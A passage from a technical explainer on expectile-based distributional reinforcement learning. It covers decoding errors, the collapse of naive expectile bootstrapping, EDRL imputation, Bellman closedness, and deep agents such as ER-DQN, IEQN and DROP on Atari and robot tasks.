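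Random fluctuations in the channels also cause decoding errors. The slow channel with τ = 0.8 from the previous section fluctuates around 7.33 with a standard deviation of about 0.55. If the decoder reads it at 7.88 and everything else is exact, the decoded probability of a reward of 4 falls from 33% to 17%. The fast channel has a standard deviation of about 1.3. If the decoder reads it at 8.63, solving the equations gives a negative probability for the reward of 4. No distribution over the three rewards then fits exactly, so the decoder has to use the one that fits best. Averaging a channel's value over many rewards before decoding reduces these errors.

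Channels near τ = 0.5 are especially sensitive to small errors, because the formula for D divides by 2τ − 1. In the running example, the 0.55-expectile is 5.03. Together with the mean and the 0.8-expectile, it gives the correct value of F between 5.03 and 7.33, which is 0.67. If the channel's value is 0.05 (about 1%) too high, the estimate of F falls to 0.56, and if it is 0.05 too low, the estimate rises to 0.77. A decoder that fits all the channels together can reduce such errors, but it can't recover detail lost to noise.

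### Why expectiles crowd towards the mean

For most distributions, expectiles lie closer to the mean than quantiles with the same τ. Here are both for a reward spread evenly between 0 and 10:

| τ | Quantile | Expectile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 3.66 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 6.34 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 7.5 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 9.09 |

The 0.9-quantile has nine times as many outcomes below it as above it. For the 0.9-expectile, the total distance to the outcomes below is nine times the total distance to those above. If rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 10, the 0.9-expectile is 7.5, because three times as many outcomes lie below 7.5 as above it and they are three times as far away on average (3.75 against 1.25). As a value moves away from the mean, the outcomes behind it become both more numerous and more distant, so the expectile doesn't have to move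 as far as the quantile to reach the same ratio.

Covering the edges of a distribution therefore takes more extreme values of τ. For a channel to settle at 9 in this example, its learning rate for positive errors must be 81 times its rate for negative ones (τ ≈ 0.988). A sign-only channel needs a ratio of only 9 to settle there.

Very heavy tails reverse the pattern. Daouia and colleagues give the equation for the expectiles of Pareto distributions, in which very large outcomes are relatively common. If the probability of a reward above x is x^−1.5 for every x above 1, the mean is 3 but the variance is infinite. The 0.99-quantile is then 21.5, while the 0.99-expectile is 35.8. The few rewards above the expectile are so large that the expectile has to be high to balance them against the rewards below it.

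### Comparing the two codes

Daouia and colleagues' formula for discrete rewards shows that an expectile is a weighted mean of all the outcomes. The formula multiplies the probability of each outcome above the expectile by τ, and the probability of each outcome below it by 1 − τ. For τ = 0.2 in the running example, the rewards 0, 4 and 10 get weights of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Even this pessimistic channel therefore rises by 1/6 when the top reward rises by 1.

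A single measurement error can therefore shift every expectile. Suppose an agent has received each of the three rewards 100 times, but a faulty sensor recorded one of the 10s as 1,000. These are the statistics of the 300 recorded rewards:

| τ | Expectile without the error | Expectile with the error | Quantile, with or without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.33 | 3.98 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4.67 | 7.97 | 4 |
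| 0.8 | 7.33 | 17.79 | 10 |

One bad record has moved the 0.8-expectile above the other 299 rewards. Expectiles also require the reward to have a finite mean, and Lu and Song's estimates of sampling error require a finite variance. Quantiles require neither, which is why Lu and Song consider them more robust to heavy tails.

With well-behaved data, using every outcome can be an advantage. In a simulation with a two-peaked distribution, Jullien and colleagues found that quantile estimates varied a lot, especially at the extremes, while expectile estimates converged very quickly. *A short note on quantile and expectile estimation in unequal probability samples* reports that estimating quantiles from expectiles gave more accurate medians in its simulations, and for one data set more accurate upper quantiles too, but it made the lower quantiles less accurate.

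Probabilities are much easier to read from quantiles than from expectiles. If the 0.8-quantile of a continuous reward is 8, the reward exceeds 8 one time in five. Knowing that the 0.8-expectile is 8 does not determine that probability. Lowet and colleagues say that expectiles lack a straightforward relationship to the cumulative distribution function, and *Expectile regression averaging method for probabilistic forecasting of electricity prices* (2024) notes that converting between expectiles and quantiles usually takes numerical approximation. Once the mean is known, however, an expectile easily gives the average amount by which the reward exceeds it, counting the excess as zero when the reward is lower. For the channel at 7.33, this average is (1 − τ)D(V) = 0.2 × 4.44 = 0.89.

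If quantile channels have evenly spaced τ values, a decoder needs only their predictions, in any order, because the predictions approximate a sample of rewards. An expectile decoder also needs the τ that goes with each prediction. In the example with known rewards, if the decoder uses τ = 0.25 instead of the correct 0.2 for the channel at 2.33, the probabilities of 0, 4 and 10 come out as about 45%, 19% and 37%. This matters when researchers have to estimate τ from measurements instead of looking it up in a program.

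A good match between the decoded and true distributions does not prove that the channels hold expectiles. In *A Local Temporal Difference Code for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Tano, Dayan and Pouget (2020) simulated a different code, in which each unit learns roughly the probability that the reward will exceed a set threshold. They then applied an expectile decoder, treating the units' reversal points and asymmetries as if they came from expectile channels. The decoder still recovered a good approximation to the reward distribution, provided the thresholds were concentrated around the most frequent rewards.

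## Learning expectiles of returns over many steps

When rewards lie many steps ahead, the two-rate rule can still update a channel using the full return after the episode ends. Each return is a sample from the return distribution, so the channel converges to the expectile of that distribution under the conditions of Bellini and colleagues' convergence theorem.

Temporal-difference learning avoids waiting for the full return by using a bootstrap target, r + γV(s′). A population of channels has many estimates for the next state, so a channel could choose V(s′) in several ways. It could use its own estimate, treat all the channels' estimates as if they were possible returns, or decode the estimates into a distribution and take possible returns from that. At τ = 0.5, the first option is ordinary temporal-difference learning and gives the correct mean. For other values of τ, the three options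 give different results.

### The channel's own estimate

The simplest target for a channel with asymmetry τ is r + γV_τ(s′), where V_τ(s′) is the same channel's estimate for the next state. Writing e_τ[X] for the τ-expectile of X, the channel settles where

V_τ(s) = e_τ[R + γV_τ(S′)]

This is a nested expectile because V_τ(S′) is itself an expectile. The static expectile, e_τ[Z(s)], is the expectile of the whole return.

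Suppose an agent flips two fair coins, one after the other. Each pays 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and there is no discounting. Before the second flip, the channel with τ = 0.2 settles at 0.2. Before the first flip, its target is therefore 0.2 after tails and 1.2 after heads, and the 0.2-expectile of these two targets is 0.40. But the total payout is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼. If V is between 0 and 1, its balance equation is

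0.2 × [½(1 − V) + ¼(2 − V)] = 0.8 × ¼V

which gives V = 4/7, or about 0.57. In the total, heads on one flip can make up for tails on the other. The nested calculation applies the pessimistic weights to each flip separately, so it misses some of this offsetting. For the same reason, a nested expectile is always at least as far from the mean as the static expectile with the same τ.

The difference grows with the number of random steps. With ten flips, the mean is 5, the static expectile at τ = 0.2 is 4.13, and the nested one is 2. With 100 flips, the three values are 50, about 47, and 20. Each extra flip moves the nested expectile another 0.3 below the mean, while the static expectile's distance from the mean grows only with the square root of the number of flips.

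A channel can reduce the difference by adding up several rewards before it bootstraps. For the ten flips at τ = 0.2:

| Rewards added up before bootstrapping | Value before the first flip |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2.86 |
| 5 | 3.80 |
| 10 (the full return) | 4.13 |

*Endpoint Replay* (2026) studies expectile targets of this kind in agents that also improve their policy. It proves that alternating between estimating values and improving the policy converges under certain conditions. In a deterministic environment, this process converges to the optimal policy, because returns differ only through the agent's actions and optimistic weights favour the better sequences of actions. In a random environment, the same weights can also favour actions that led to high returns only by luck.

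Learning remains stable when each channel uses its own next-state estimate in its target. If every next-state estimate changes by at most 1, every target changes by at most γ, and so does the expectile of the targets. Repeated exact backups therefore converge to a single set of nested expectiles. These differ from the expectiles of the return unless the randomness is confined to one step. For example, if state A leads to the lever without any reward or chance event, every expectile at A is exactly γ times the corresponding expectile at the lever, so the channel's own estimate is the right one to use in the target.

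Random transitions can cause errors even when each episode has only one reward. In an example from the supplement by Tano and colleagues, a state leads with equal probability to branch a or branch b. Branch a always gives a reward of 1, and branch b gives 1 or 2 with equal probability. The return is therefore 1 with probability ¾ and 2 with probability ¼. They work through the example with quantiles. The channel for the 0.6-quantile learns 1 for branch a and 2 for branch b, which leads it to learn 2 for the starting state, where the correct value is 1. They say that expectile channels have the same problem, though the errors are smaller here. At τ = 0.8, an expectile channel learns 1 for branch a and 1.8 for branch b, which gives 1.64 for the starting state instead of 1.57. In a maze where an agent wandered at random until it reached a rewarded square, their quantile channels also overestimated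 how often some of the rewards would occur.

### Other channels' estimates as samples

Quantile methods instead treat the next state's quantiles as equally likely returns, discount them, add the reward, and use every result as a target for every channel. This works reasonably well because evenly spaced quantiles resemble a sample from the distribution. Rowland and colleagues first tried to learn expectiles the same way, changing only the loss.

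Take the running example, with a final reward of 0, 4 or 10, and put states without rewards or discounting in front of it. In the last state before the reward, the channels with τ = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 have settled at 2.33, 4.67 and 7.33. One step earlier, all three channels receive these numbers as equally likely targets. For τ = 0.2, the balance equation (multiplied by 3) is

0.2 × [(4.67 − V) + (7.33 − V)] = 0.8 × (V − 2.33)

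so V = 3.56. The channel with τ = 0.5 takes the average of the three targets, which is 4.78, and the channel with τ = 0.8 settles at 6.06. Nothing random happened on this step, so none of the three values should have changed. Repeating the calculation gives:

| Steps before the last state | τ = 0.2 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.33 | 4.67 | 7.33 |
| 1 | 3.56 | 4.78 | 6.06 |
| 2 | 4.18 | 4.80 | 5.43 |
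| 3 | 4.49 | 4.80 | 5.11 |

The distance between the outer channels halves at each step, from 5 to 2.5, 1.25 and 0.63. The estimate of the mean also moves away from 4.67, because the plain average of a few expectiles generally differs from the mean.

The collapse happens because expectiles are closer to the mean than the outcomes they summarise. When 2.33, 4.67 and 7.33 are treated as returns, they vary less than the real reward, so their expectiles are even closer together. Rowland and colleagues call this a "type error" because the update uses a statistic as if it were a sample.

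More channels would not solve the problem. Suppose there is a channel for every τ, and the final reward comes from the lever that pays 10 or nothing. The channels' values are spread evenly between 0 and 10, so the update treats every payout in that range as equally likely. One step before the lever, the channel with τ = 0.9 learns 7.5 instead of the correct 9.

Rowland and colleagues saw the collapse in a chain of states with a two-peaked reward at the end and γ = 0.9. The naive expectiles fitted the reward accurately in the last state, but they shrank to a single point within a few backups. C51 instead learned distributions that were too wide, because each backup split some probability between neighbouring bins. Jullien and colleagues report that agents trained with the Huber loss, whose minimisers lie between quantiles and expectiles, also learn distributions that collapse to their mean.

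### Imputing a distribution first

Rowland and colleagues' solution was to add a decoding step before each update. They called the resulting method expectile distributional reinforcement learning, or EDRL. After the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r, the method works as follows:

1. Take the channels' current estimates for s′.
2. Find N equally likely points z₁, …, z_N whose expectiles match those estimates.
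3. Replace each point z by r + γz.
4. Move each channel's estimate for s down the slope of its expectile loss, averaged over the N new points.

The fourth step applies the two-rate rule to N targets at once. For an agent that chooses its actions, each state-action pair has its own estimates.

In the running example, the second step turns 2.33, 4.67 and 7.33 back into 0, 4 and 10. These points have the same expectiles, 2.33, 4.67 and 7.33, so the channels can pass the expectiles back through any number of reward-free steps without a collapse.

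EDRL is not always exact, as the two coin flips show. Before the second flip, the channels with τ = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 settle at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. If the decoder looks for three equally likely points, it finds −0.1, 0.5 and 1.1. These have the right expectiles, even though the coin never pays any of those amounts. Adding the first flip gives six equally likely totals, whose 0.2-expectile is 0.60. Here are the results of all the methods at τ = 0.2:

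| Bootstrap target | Value before the first flip |
|---|---|
| The channel's own estimate | 0.40 |
| The three channels' estimates as samples | 0.68 |
| Three imputed points | 0.60 |
| Correct static expectile | 0.57 |

Using the channel's own estimate exaggerates the pessimism, and using the channels' estimates as samples understates it. Imputation is the most accurate here, and it would be exact if the decoder were restricted to a coin's possible payoffs, 0 and 1.

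### Which statistics can be learned exactly?

The ordinary Bellman equation calculates a state's mean return from its rewards, the discount factor and the mean returns of the next states. Rowland and colleagues asked which other statistics can be calculated this way. They call a set of statistics Bellman closed if the statistics for a state can be calculated from its rewards, the discount factor and the same statistics for the next states, using a formula that works in every environment.

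The mean and the mean square together are Bellman closed. If the reward is r and the next state's return is Z, then

E[(r + γZ)²] = r² + 2rγE[Z] + γ²E[Z²]

so the new mean square depends only on r, γ and the two old statistics. The variance follows from these two numbers. More generally, the first K moments, which are the means of Z, Z², and so on up to Z to the power K, are closed for any K.

Rowland and colleagues consider finite sets of statistics of the form E[h(Z)], where h is a fixed function of the return. They prove that, with discounting, such a set is closed only if it carries the same information as a set of moments. If the set is closed, each function h(r + γx) must be a weighted sum of the original functions and a constant for every r, so the functions must stay within a limited family when shifted by r. By a theorem of Engert (1970), such a family consists of powers of x, possibly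 multiplied by exponentials. Discounting rules out the exponentials because it turns e^(λx) into e^(λγx), a new function each time, which leaves only the powers.

The statistics in C51's bins have the form E[h(Z)] but are not moments, so by this theorem they are not closed. The theorem does not cover expectiles because, apart from the mean, they do not have this form. A statistic of this form, evaluated on an equal mixture of two distributions, is the average of its values on the two. But the 0.8-expectile is 0 for a sure payout of 0, 10 for a sure payout of 10, and 8, not 5, for an equal mixture of them.

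The coin example shows that the set of expectiles with τ = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 is not Bellman closed. These three channels have the same values for an ordinary coin as for a three-sided one that pays −0.1, 0.5 or 1.1. But if the agent flips a fair coin before either one, the 0.2-expectile of the total reward is 0.57 with the ordinary coin and 0.60 with the three-sided one. No formula that uses only the three expectiles can give both answers. Similar examples exist for any finite set of expectiles other than the mean alone.

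*Bellman Unbiasedness* (Cho, Han and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to statistics that are not of the form E[h(Z)] and shows that the maximum and the minimum are Bellman closed. The maximum is closed because the highest possible return from a state is the largest possible value of the reward plus γ times the next state's highest return. Expectiles approach the maximum as τ goes to 1 and the minimum as τ goes to 0, so these two limits and the mean are closed, but no other single expectile is. The paper also proves that storing a finite set of additional statistics with quantiles can never make them closed.

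They then add a second requirement, because an agent usually sees only samples of the next states and doesn't know their probabilities. It should be possible to estimate the current state's statistics, without systematic error, from the statistics of a few sampled next states. The mean and variance meet this requirement, but the maximum doesn't, because a small sample can miss the best next state. When returns are discounted, the only finite sets of statistics that meet both requirements are those equivalent to moments. The second requirement matters less for EDRL than it may seem, because EDRL never estimates an expectile from a few next states in one go. It takes small steps down the slope of the loss, and Rowland and colleagues show that a sampled next state gives the correct slope on average for the imputed distributions.

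A set of statistics that is not closed can still give accurate estimates. For bins and quantiles, Rowland and colleagues prove that the average error over all the statistics falls towards zero as their number grows, though the guarantee can be loose. With γ = 0.9, rewards between −1 and 1 and 200 quantiles, it only limits the average error to 3.2, while returns range from −10 to 10. Individual statistics can also stay wrong however many are used. In one of their examples, the learned median differs from the true one by γ for any number of quantiles, because none of the quantiles reflects a small chance of a reward of zero. Their evidence that EDRL is accurate comes from experiments.

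### Getting the mean right

An agent trying to maximize its average return needs accurate means more than an accurate distribution. EDRL learns these means exactly if it includes the channel with τ = 0.5 and the imputed points match that channel's estimate. The 0.5-expectile of a distribution is its mean, so the imputed points have the right mean. Discounting them and adding the reward keeps the mean right, and the τ = 0.5 channel then learns it. Rowland and colleagues call this property mean consistency.

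Quantile methods do not learn exact means. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 with a probability of 1 in 40 and otherwise 0, while another always gives 0.0125. The first action has twice the mean of the second. But for an agent with ten evenly spaced quantiles, the highest at τ = 0.95, all ten are 0 for the first action, so the agent estimates its mean as 0 and picks the second. C51 learns exact means if all returns lie within its grid.

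Rowland and colleagues demonstrated the consequences in a problem with five states. The agent first chooses between two paths, each ending in a random reward. On one path the reward is at least 0, has a long tail of high values and averages 1. On the other it is at most 1.85, has a long tail of low values and averages 0.85. The C51-style learner had bins at 0, 1 and 2, so it counted rewards above 2 as 2 and rewards below 0 as 0, which changes the means to about 0.86 and 1.01. Quantiles also capture too little of the tails. With three quantiles, for example, the estimated means would be about 0.89 and 0.96. Both methods chose the worse path, while EDRL learned both means correctly and chose the better one. A wider grid or more quantiles would have corrected the choice. Because the problem was designed to expose this weakness, it doesn't show how often the error changes decisions in practice.

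### The 15-state chain

Rowland and colleagues tested EDRL over longer distances on a chain of 15 states. The agent starts at the left end and always tries to move right. Each move succeeds with probability 0.95 and otherwise sends the agent back to the start, with a reward of −1. Reaching the right end gives +1 and finishes the episode, and γ is 0.99. About half the episodes go straight to the end. Each failed move lowers the return by roughly 1 and delays the final reward, so the return distribution at the start has several separate peaks.

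The researchers estimated the true expectiles from 1,000 simulated episodes. They then trained EDRL and the naive method for 30,000 steps each, with 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 expectiles. With nine expectiles, the naive method's estimates for the start state collapsed towards each other. Its errors grew with the distance from the goal and with the number of expectiles. EDRL's errors were much smaller and stayed fairly low in all these conditions. Using more expectiles always brought EDRL's whole decoded distribution closer to the true one. The patterns were similar when the final reward followed a uniform distribution or a bell curve.

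They also tried imputation on the Huber version of quantile learning, which many deep-learning agents use. Decoding the Huber statistics before each update greatly reduced errors on the same chain. The standard method is inaccurate partly because it treats these statistics as samples, the same mistake that makes naive expectiles collapse.

### Avoiding the decoding step

EDRL's decoding is slow, although Rowland and colleagues kept training times comparable to a quantile agent's by using only 11 expectiles and several processors in parallel. To avoid decoding, Jullien and colleagues built an agent that learns quantiles and expectiles side by side. It trains the expectiles on targets that use the quantiles as samples. A small extra network learns the relation between the two, so the agent doesn't have to solve equations. They prove that this method approaches the true return distribution as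 the numbers of quantiles and expectiles grow without limit.

An agent can also learn the distribution in another form and calculate expectiles from it. *φTD* (Mousseau, Kastner and colleagues, 2026) uses characteristic functions. The characteristic function of a return Z gives the average of e^(iωZ) at every frequency ω, and it determines the distribution. It also has a simple Bellman equation, in which the target's characteristic function at ω is e^(iωr) times the next state's characteristic function at γω. No finite list of frequencies would be closed, because γω is usually not on the list, but the agent stores a distribution for each state, from which it can calculate the function at any frequency.

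Mousseau and colleagues' agent minimises the squared difference between the predicted and target functions at randomly chosen frequencies. With the right weighting of frequencies, this is equivalent to finding the distribution closest to the target among those the agent can represent. Unlike C51 and quantile methods, the agent can learn both the locations and the probabilities of its points, or use a mixture of smooth curves. When restricted to bins or to quantiles, it reaches the same solutions as the older methods.

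### Targets that a neuron could compute

If the channels are neurons, the choice of target also determines which cells have to communicate. A channel can use its own next-state estimate without input from the others, but sampling other channels' estimates requires random connections to them. Imputation requires the estimates and asymmetries of the whole population, and the brain would have to solve the decoding problem each time its neurons compute a prediction error. Tano and colleagues consider this a serious problem for the expectile theory of dopamine and propose their threshold-based code, the Laplace code, as an alternative.

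Besides its reward threshold θ, each unit has its own discount factor γ. In its simplest form, the unit counts a reward above the threshold as 1 and any other reward as 0, then applies the ordinary temporal-difference rule to these ones and zeros. It therefore learns

V(s) = P(R₀ > θ) + γP(R₁ > θ) + γ²P(R₂ > θ) + …

Each unit estimates the mean of a discounted sum, so the ordinary Bellman equation holds and the unit's own next-state estimate is the right target. The units together still carry distributional information because they count different rewards.

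Comparing units with different discount factors then shows when the rewards will come. For the two coin flips and a threshold between 0 and 1, a unit with γ = 0.9 learns 0.95 and a unit with γ = 0.5 learns 0.75. Because only two rewards are to come, the difference of 0.20 must equal 0.4 × P(R₁ > θ), so the second reward exceeds the threshold with probability 0.5, and so does the first. For longer sequences, Tano and colleagues use a linear decoder, which becomes less precise for rewards further in the future. The learning rule does not depend on this decoder, whereas EDRL needs imputation to learn. If an episode suddenly becomes shorter, the agent can immediately leave out the later rewards, while expectile channels have to relearn their values.

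These units learn the distribution of each reward separately, which does not determine the distribution of the return when an episode has several rewards. Suppose the second coin always lands the same way as the first. Each flip still gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, so each unit's value before the first flip is the same as it would be if the flips were independent, although the total can now only be 0 or 2. Tano and colleagues handle such cases by adding units that respond to sums of consecutive rewards. The full code needs on the order of N³ units, compared with N for expectiles. Without the extra units, the code recovers the return distribution only if each episode has a single reward, which they note is true of most neuroscience experiments.

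It is also true of the experiments behind the expectile theory. Dabney and colleagues write the prediction error of channel i as

δ = r + γVⱼ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)

where Vⱼ(s′) is a sample from the next state's distribution. If the sample is simply the estimate of a randomly chosen channel, this works for quantiles, but it makes expectiles collapse. Expectile channels need a sample from an imputed distribution. Dabney and colleagues' simulations of the mouse experiments focused on immediate rewards, although they add that the same algorithm learns distributions of returns over several steps.

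In their tasks, a mouse received at most one reward per trial, sometimes after an odour cue. When the reward arrives, there is nothing further to predict, so every choice of target gives the same error, r − Vᵢ(s), and responses at that moment can't show which target the brain uses. The delay between cue and reward could be more informative. If the brain treats the delay as a series of states, using other channels' estimates as samples would make predictions much more alike across channels at the cue than just before the reward. Using a channel's own estimate or accurate imputation would preserve the differences between channels, and an experiment would need chance events at more than one step to distinguish these two methods.

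## Expectile losses in deep reinforcement learning

An agent that plays Atari games sees too many screens to store a set of expectiles for each one. Instead, it uses a neural network to compute them from the screen, so the two-rate rule now adjusts the network's weights.

### From learning rule to training loss

The first several layers of DQN's network turn the screen into a few hundred numbers called features. The last layer computes each action's value as a weighted sum of the features. An expectile network has the same early layers but several outputs, or heads, for each action, one for each τ. With 6 actions and 11 expectiles, it has 66 heads.

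Each head's loss is the asymmetric squared error for its own τ. Training adds up the losses and moves every weight a small step down the slope of the total. Suppose the reward is 0, 4 or 10 with equal chance, and the heads for τ = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 have settled at 2.33, 4.67 and 7.33. Each reward then pushes each head by its prediction error times τ or 1 − τ:

| Reward | τ = 0.2 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.8 |
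|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.87 | −2.33 | −1.47 |
| 4 | +0.33 | −0.33 | −0.67 |
| 10 | +1.53 | +2.67 | +2.13 |

The updates in each column add up to zero, so the heads do not change on average. If each head's value were stored separately, an update would change only that value. In a network, the updates also change the earlier layers, which all the heads share. An ordinary network would train those layers using only the updates in the middle column.

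This design does not force the heads to stay in order, so the head for τ = 0.8 can give a lower estimate than the head for τ = 0.2. Jullien and colleagues note that quantile estimates also cross, and that crossings seem to be less common with expectiles.

### ER-DQN on 57 Atari games

Rowland and colleagues tested expectiles in a deep agent called ER-DQN in 2019. It uses the network of QR-DQN, the quantile agent from 2017, with 11 expectile heads per action and τ evenly spaced from 0.01 to 0.99. The sixth head, with τ = 0.5, predicts the mean, and the agent picks the action with the highest predicted mean. QR-DQN instead estimates the mean by averaging its 200 quantiles. ER-DQN learns its expectiles with EDRL, so it has to decode them before each update.

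The researchers ran ER-DQN, DQN, QR-DQN and a naive expectile agent three times on each of 57 games. The naive agent had 201 expectiles and used them directly as samples. ER-DQN's mean score, relative to human players, was substantially higher than those of QR-DQN and the naive agent. Game by game, its best scores beat QR-DQN's in 33 games, fell short in 22 and tied in 2. Against the naive agent, it won 38, lost 16 and tied 3. The differences were very uneven:

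| Game | QR-DQN | Naive expectiles | ER-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 15,475 | 25,177 | 91,189 |
| Centipede | 11,465 | 12,325 | 22,506 |
| Beam Rider | 25,096 | 29,543 | 48,230 |
| Breakout | 505 | 539 | 510 |
| Name This Game | 20,509 | 17,065 | 13,091 |
| Tennis | 22.8 | 22.7 | 5.8 |

A few games, such as Phoenix, can raise a mean a lot. The count of wins is weaker evidence for ER-DQN, since 55 fair coin flips would split 33 to 22 or more unevenly about 18% of the time.

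Rowland and colleagues limited the computation needed for decoding, but Jullien and colleagues found that decoding still made training about 25 times slower on their equipment. A run without decoding took them about 50 hours, so one with it would have taken about seven weeks. They left decoding out of their experiments and therefore never compared their agent with ER-DQN.

### How the Huber loss loses the distribution

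Many quantile agents use the Huber loss, which is quadratic only for errors up to κ, but still treat the values they learn as samples of the return.

Take the reward of 0, 4 or 10 again, put states without rewards or discounting in front of it, and train three heads with κ = 1:

| Steps before the last state | τ = 0.2 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 4 | 9.0 |
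| 2 | 1.5 | 4 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 4 | 8.0 |

The gap between the outer heads shrinks by 1 at each step, even though the steps involve no randomness. If the rewards were a tenth as large, the heads would learn exact expectiles and the gap would halve at each step.

Jullien and colleagues measured the effect in IQN, a successor of QR-DQN. IQN's network takes τ as an extra input instead of having fixed heads, so it can compute any quantile. At the end of training on Atari games, the gap between the 0.1- and 0.9-quantiles, relative to the size of the predicted values, was 1.25 with the pure quantile loss and 0.14 with the Huber loss.

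### Using quantiles to supply the samples

Jullien and colleagues' agent, IEQN, avoids the collapse by learning quantiles alongside expectiles. Every quantile of a varying return is also an expectile, but for a different τ. In the running example, the median is 4, which is the 0.4-expectile. A main network learns the expectiles, and a small second network, the mapper, learns which τ gives each quantile. One update works as follows:

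1. Draw several random fractions between 0 and 1.
2. Use the mapper to convert each fraction into the τ of the matching expectile, and read off that expectile for the next state. Discount the results and add the reward.
3. Train the main network on these targets with the expectile loss, using the original fractions as its τ values.
4. Train the mapper on the same targets with the quantile loss.

In the running example, a perfect mapper converts the fractions 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6 to τ = 0, 0.4 and 1. The expectiles at these values of τ are 0, 4 and 10, which are the actual rewards, so the second step replaces decoding.

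The first test of the combined expectile-quantile method used a chain of four states with a two-peaked reward at the end. With expectiles alone, the estimated distribution collapsed as it was propagated back to the first state. Quantiles alone preserved the spread but still fitted the reward poorly when training ended. The combined method preserved the spread and fitted the reward well.

The next experiment used five Atari games, with five runs per game of 200 million frames each. At every step, the game had a 25% chance of repeating the previous action, which made the returns more random. IEQN learned more slowly at first than the Huber version of IQN but ended with similar performance. It beat the pure quantile version (p ≈ 0.012) and a naive expectile agent. It also preserved much more of the distribution's spread than the Huber version, with a gap of 0.72 between its 0.1- and 0.9-quantiles.

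Nobody knows the true gap in these games, so a wider gap is not necessarily more accurate. In Battlezone, Jullien and colleagues compared the predicted variance with the variance of returns in actual play. The Huber agent predicted very little variance, while IEQN's prediction came closer to the observed value as training went on. They report this comparison only for Battlezone and only for the first 50 million steps.

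Their Atari agent also uses the same mapper for all states and actions, a shortcut that their convergence proof doesn't cover. This is correct if all return distributions differ only in location and width. In the running example, the median is the 0.4-expectile, while for any symmetric distribution it is the 0.5-expectile, so one mapper can't be right for both. Jullien and colleagues expect the shortcut to fail when an action can lead to drastically different outcomes.

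### An objection to the two-rate rule

Kobayashi (2024), in *DROP*, objects to the two-rate rule itself. Kobayashi calls it a heuristic and worries that the abrupt change of learning rate at δ = 0 makes learning unstable. The alternative comes from "control as inference", an approach that treats choosing actions as a problem in probability. It introduces a variable O, which is 1 if the future is optimal and 0 if not, and assumes that

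P(O = 1 | s, a) = exp(β(Q(s, a) − R_max))

P(O = 1 | s) = exp(β(V(s) − R_max))

Here Q(s, a) is the mean return after taking action a in state s, β is a positive number, and R_max is an upper limit on returns that keeps the probabilities below 1. Training adjusts V to bring the second probability close to the first, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Kobayashi works out the slope of this divergence, drops a positive factor and replaces Q(s, a) with the bootstrap target. This gives the update

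V ← V + α(exp(βδ) − 1)/β

The effect of positive errors grows exponentially with their size, while the effect of negative errors levels off at −1/β, so the estimate is optimistic. For pessimism, Kobayashi instead assumes that the probability of a non-optimal future falls exponentially as the return rises, which gives the same formula with a negative β. As β approaches 0, the update becomes the ordinary one.

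Kobayashi says that these estimates may be neither quantiles nor expectiles. For an immediate reward and a constant β, the update averages zero when

V = ln(E[exp(βR)])/β

This is indeed neither. For the reward of 0, 4 or 10 with β = 0.092 and −0.092, it gives 5.45 and 3.93.

The full agent, DROP, has nine value estimates ranging from pessimistic to optimistic. The target for each estimate uses that estimate's own value for the next state, and the median of the nine transformed errors trains the policy. Kobayashi tested DROP on six simulated robot tasks with 12 runs each. Agents with a single optimistic, neutral or pessimistic estimate did well on different tasks, but only DROP succeeded on all six. A version with the two-rate rule generally did poorly, and in some tasks its prediction errors never stabilized.

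This is evidence against one way of using the rule. Kobayashi chose the number of estimates and the range of biases by testing DROP, then used the same settings for the two-rate version. At the strongest setting, that version weights errors of one sign four times as heavily as errors of the other, whatever their size. DROP's ratio is 2.5 for the largest expected errors and close to 1 for small ones, so the two agents had quite different amounts of bias.

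The rule also has more theory behind it than "heuristic" suggests. It follows the slope of the expectile loss, and its updates shrink smoothly to zero as the error does, even though the learning rate jumps when the error changes sign. The two-rate version also used each estimate to compute its own target, so it learned nested expectiles, which exaggerate the bias. That may partly explain why its value distributions were too broad in a small navigation problem. But some of them extended beyond the highest possible return, which nested expectiles can't do, so estimation errors must also have contributed.

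### Why agents that act on the mean benefit

Like C51, ER-DQN, QR-DQN and IQN choose actions by their estimated mean return, so the rest of the distribution can raise their scores only by helping them learn. If ER-DQN kept a separate table entry for every state, action and τ, and decoded its expectiles exactly, its τ = 0.5 entries would receive the ordinary Q-learning update and it would choose the same actions as an ordinary learner. Any advantage that the distribution gives ER-DQN over DQN must therefore come from the network, either because the extra heads improve the shared features or because the loss is easier to optimise.

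Rowland and colleagues suggest that ER-DQN does better than other distributional agents partly because it learns exact means, though they left this for others to test. Learning exact means can't explain an advantage over DQN, because DQN also learns means directly.

The number of predictions does not fully explain the gain, because the naive expectile agent had 18 times as many heads as ER-DQN and a lower mean score. An accurate distribution does not seem to be essential, since the Huber version of IQN loses most of the spread and still scores as well as IEQN. Both agents use a squared loss for small errors, so their updates shrink as a prediction approaches its target. The agent with the pure quantile loss, whose updates don't shrink, scored lower despite having the widest distribution. Jullien and colleagues' results therefore favour smoother optimisation as an explanation for the differences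 among distributional agents.

Comparisons among these agents provide less evidence about whether the extra heads improve the features, because all of the agents have extra predictions to learn. One could test this by training the extra heads without letting them change the shared layers. If the advantage over DQN disappeared, the advantage probably came from better features.

The benefit also depends on the method and the task. Kobayashi compared SAC, a widely used agent for robot control, with DSAC-T, a distributional version from 2025, on three further tasks and found no noticeable difference between them, while DROP did better than both. DSAC-T assumes that returns follow a bell curve, and Kobayashi thinks this assumption fitted the true distributions too poorly to help.

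### Implicit Q-learning: expectiles over actions

The same loss has a different use in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience. Ordinary Q-learning uses the value of the next action that looks best in its target. That action may not appear in the dataset, and the network may have badly overestimated its value. The agent can't try the action to correct the estimate, so the error spreads to earlier states.

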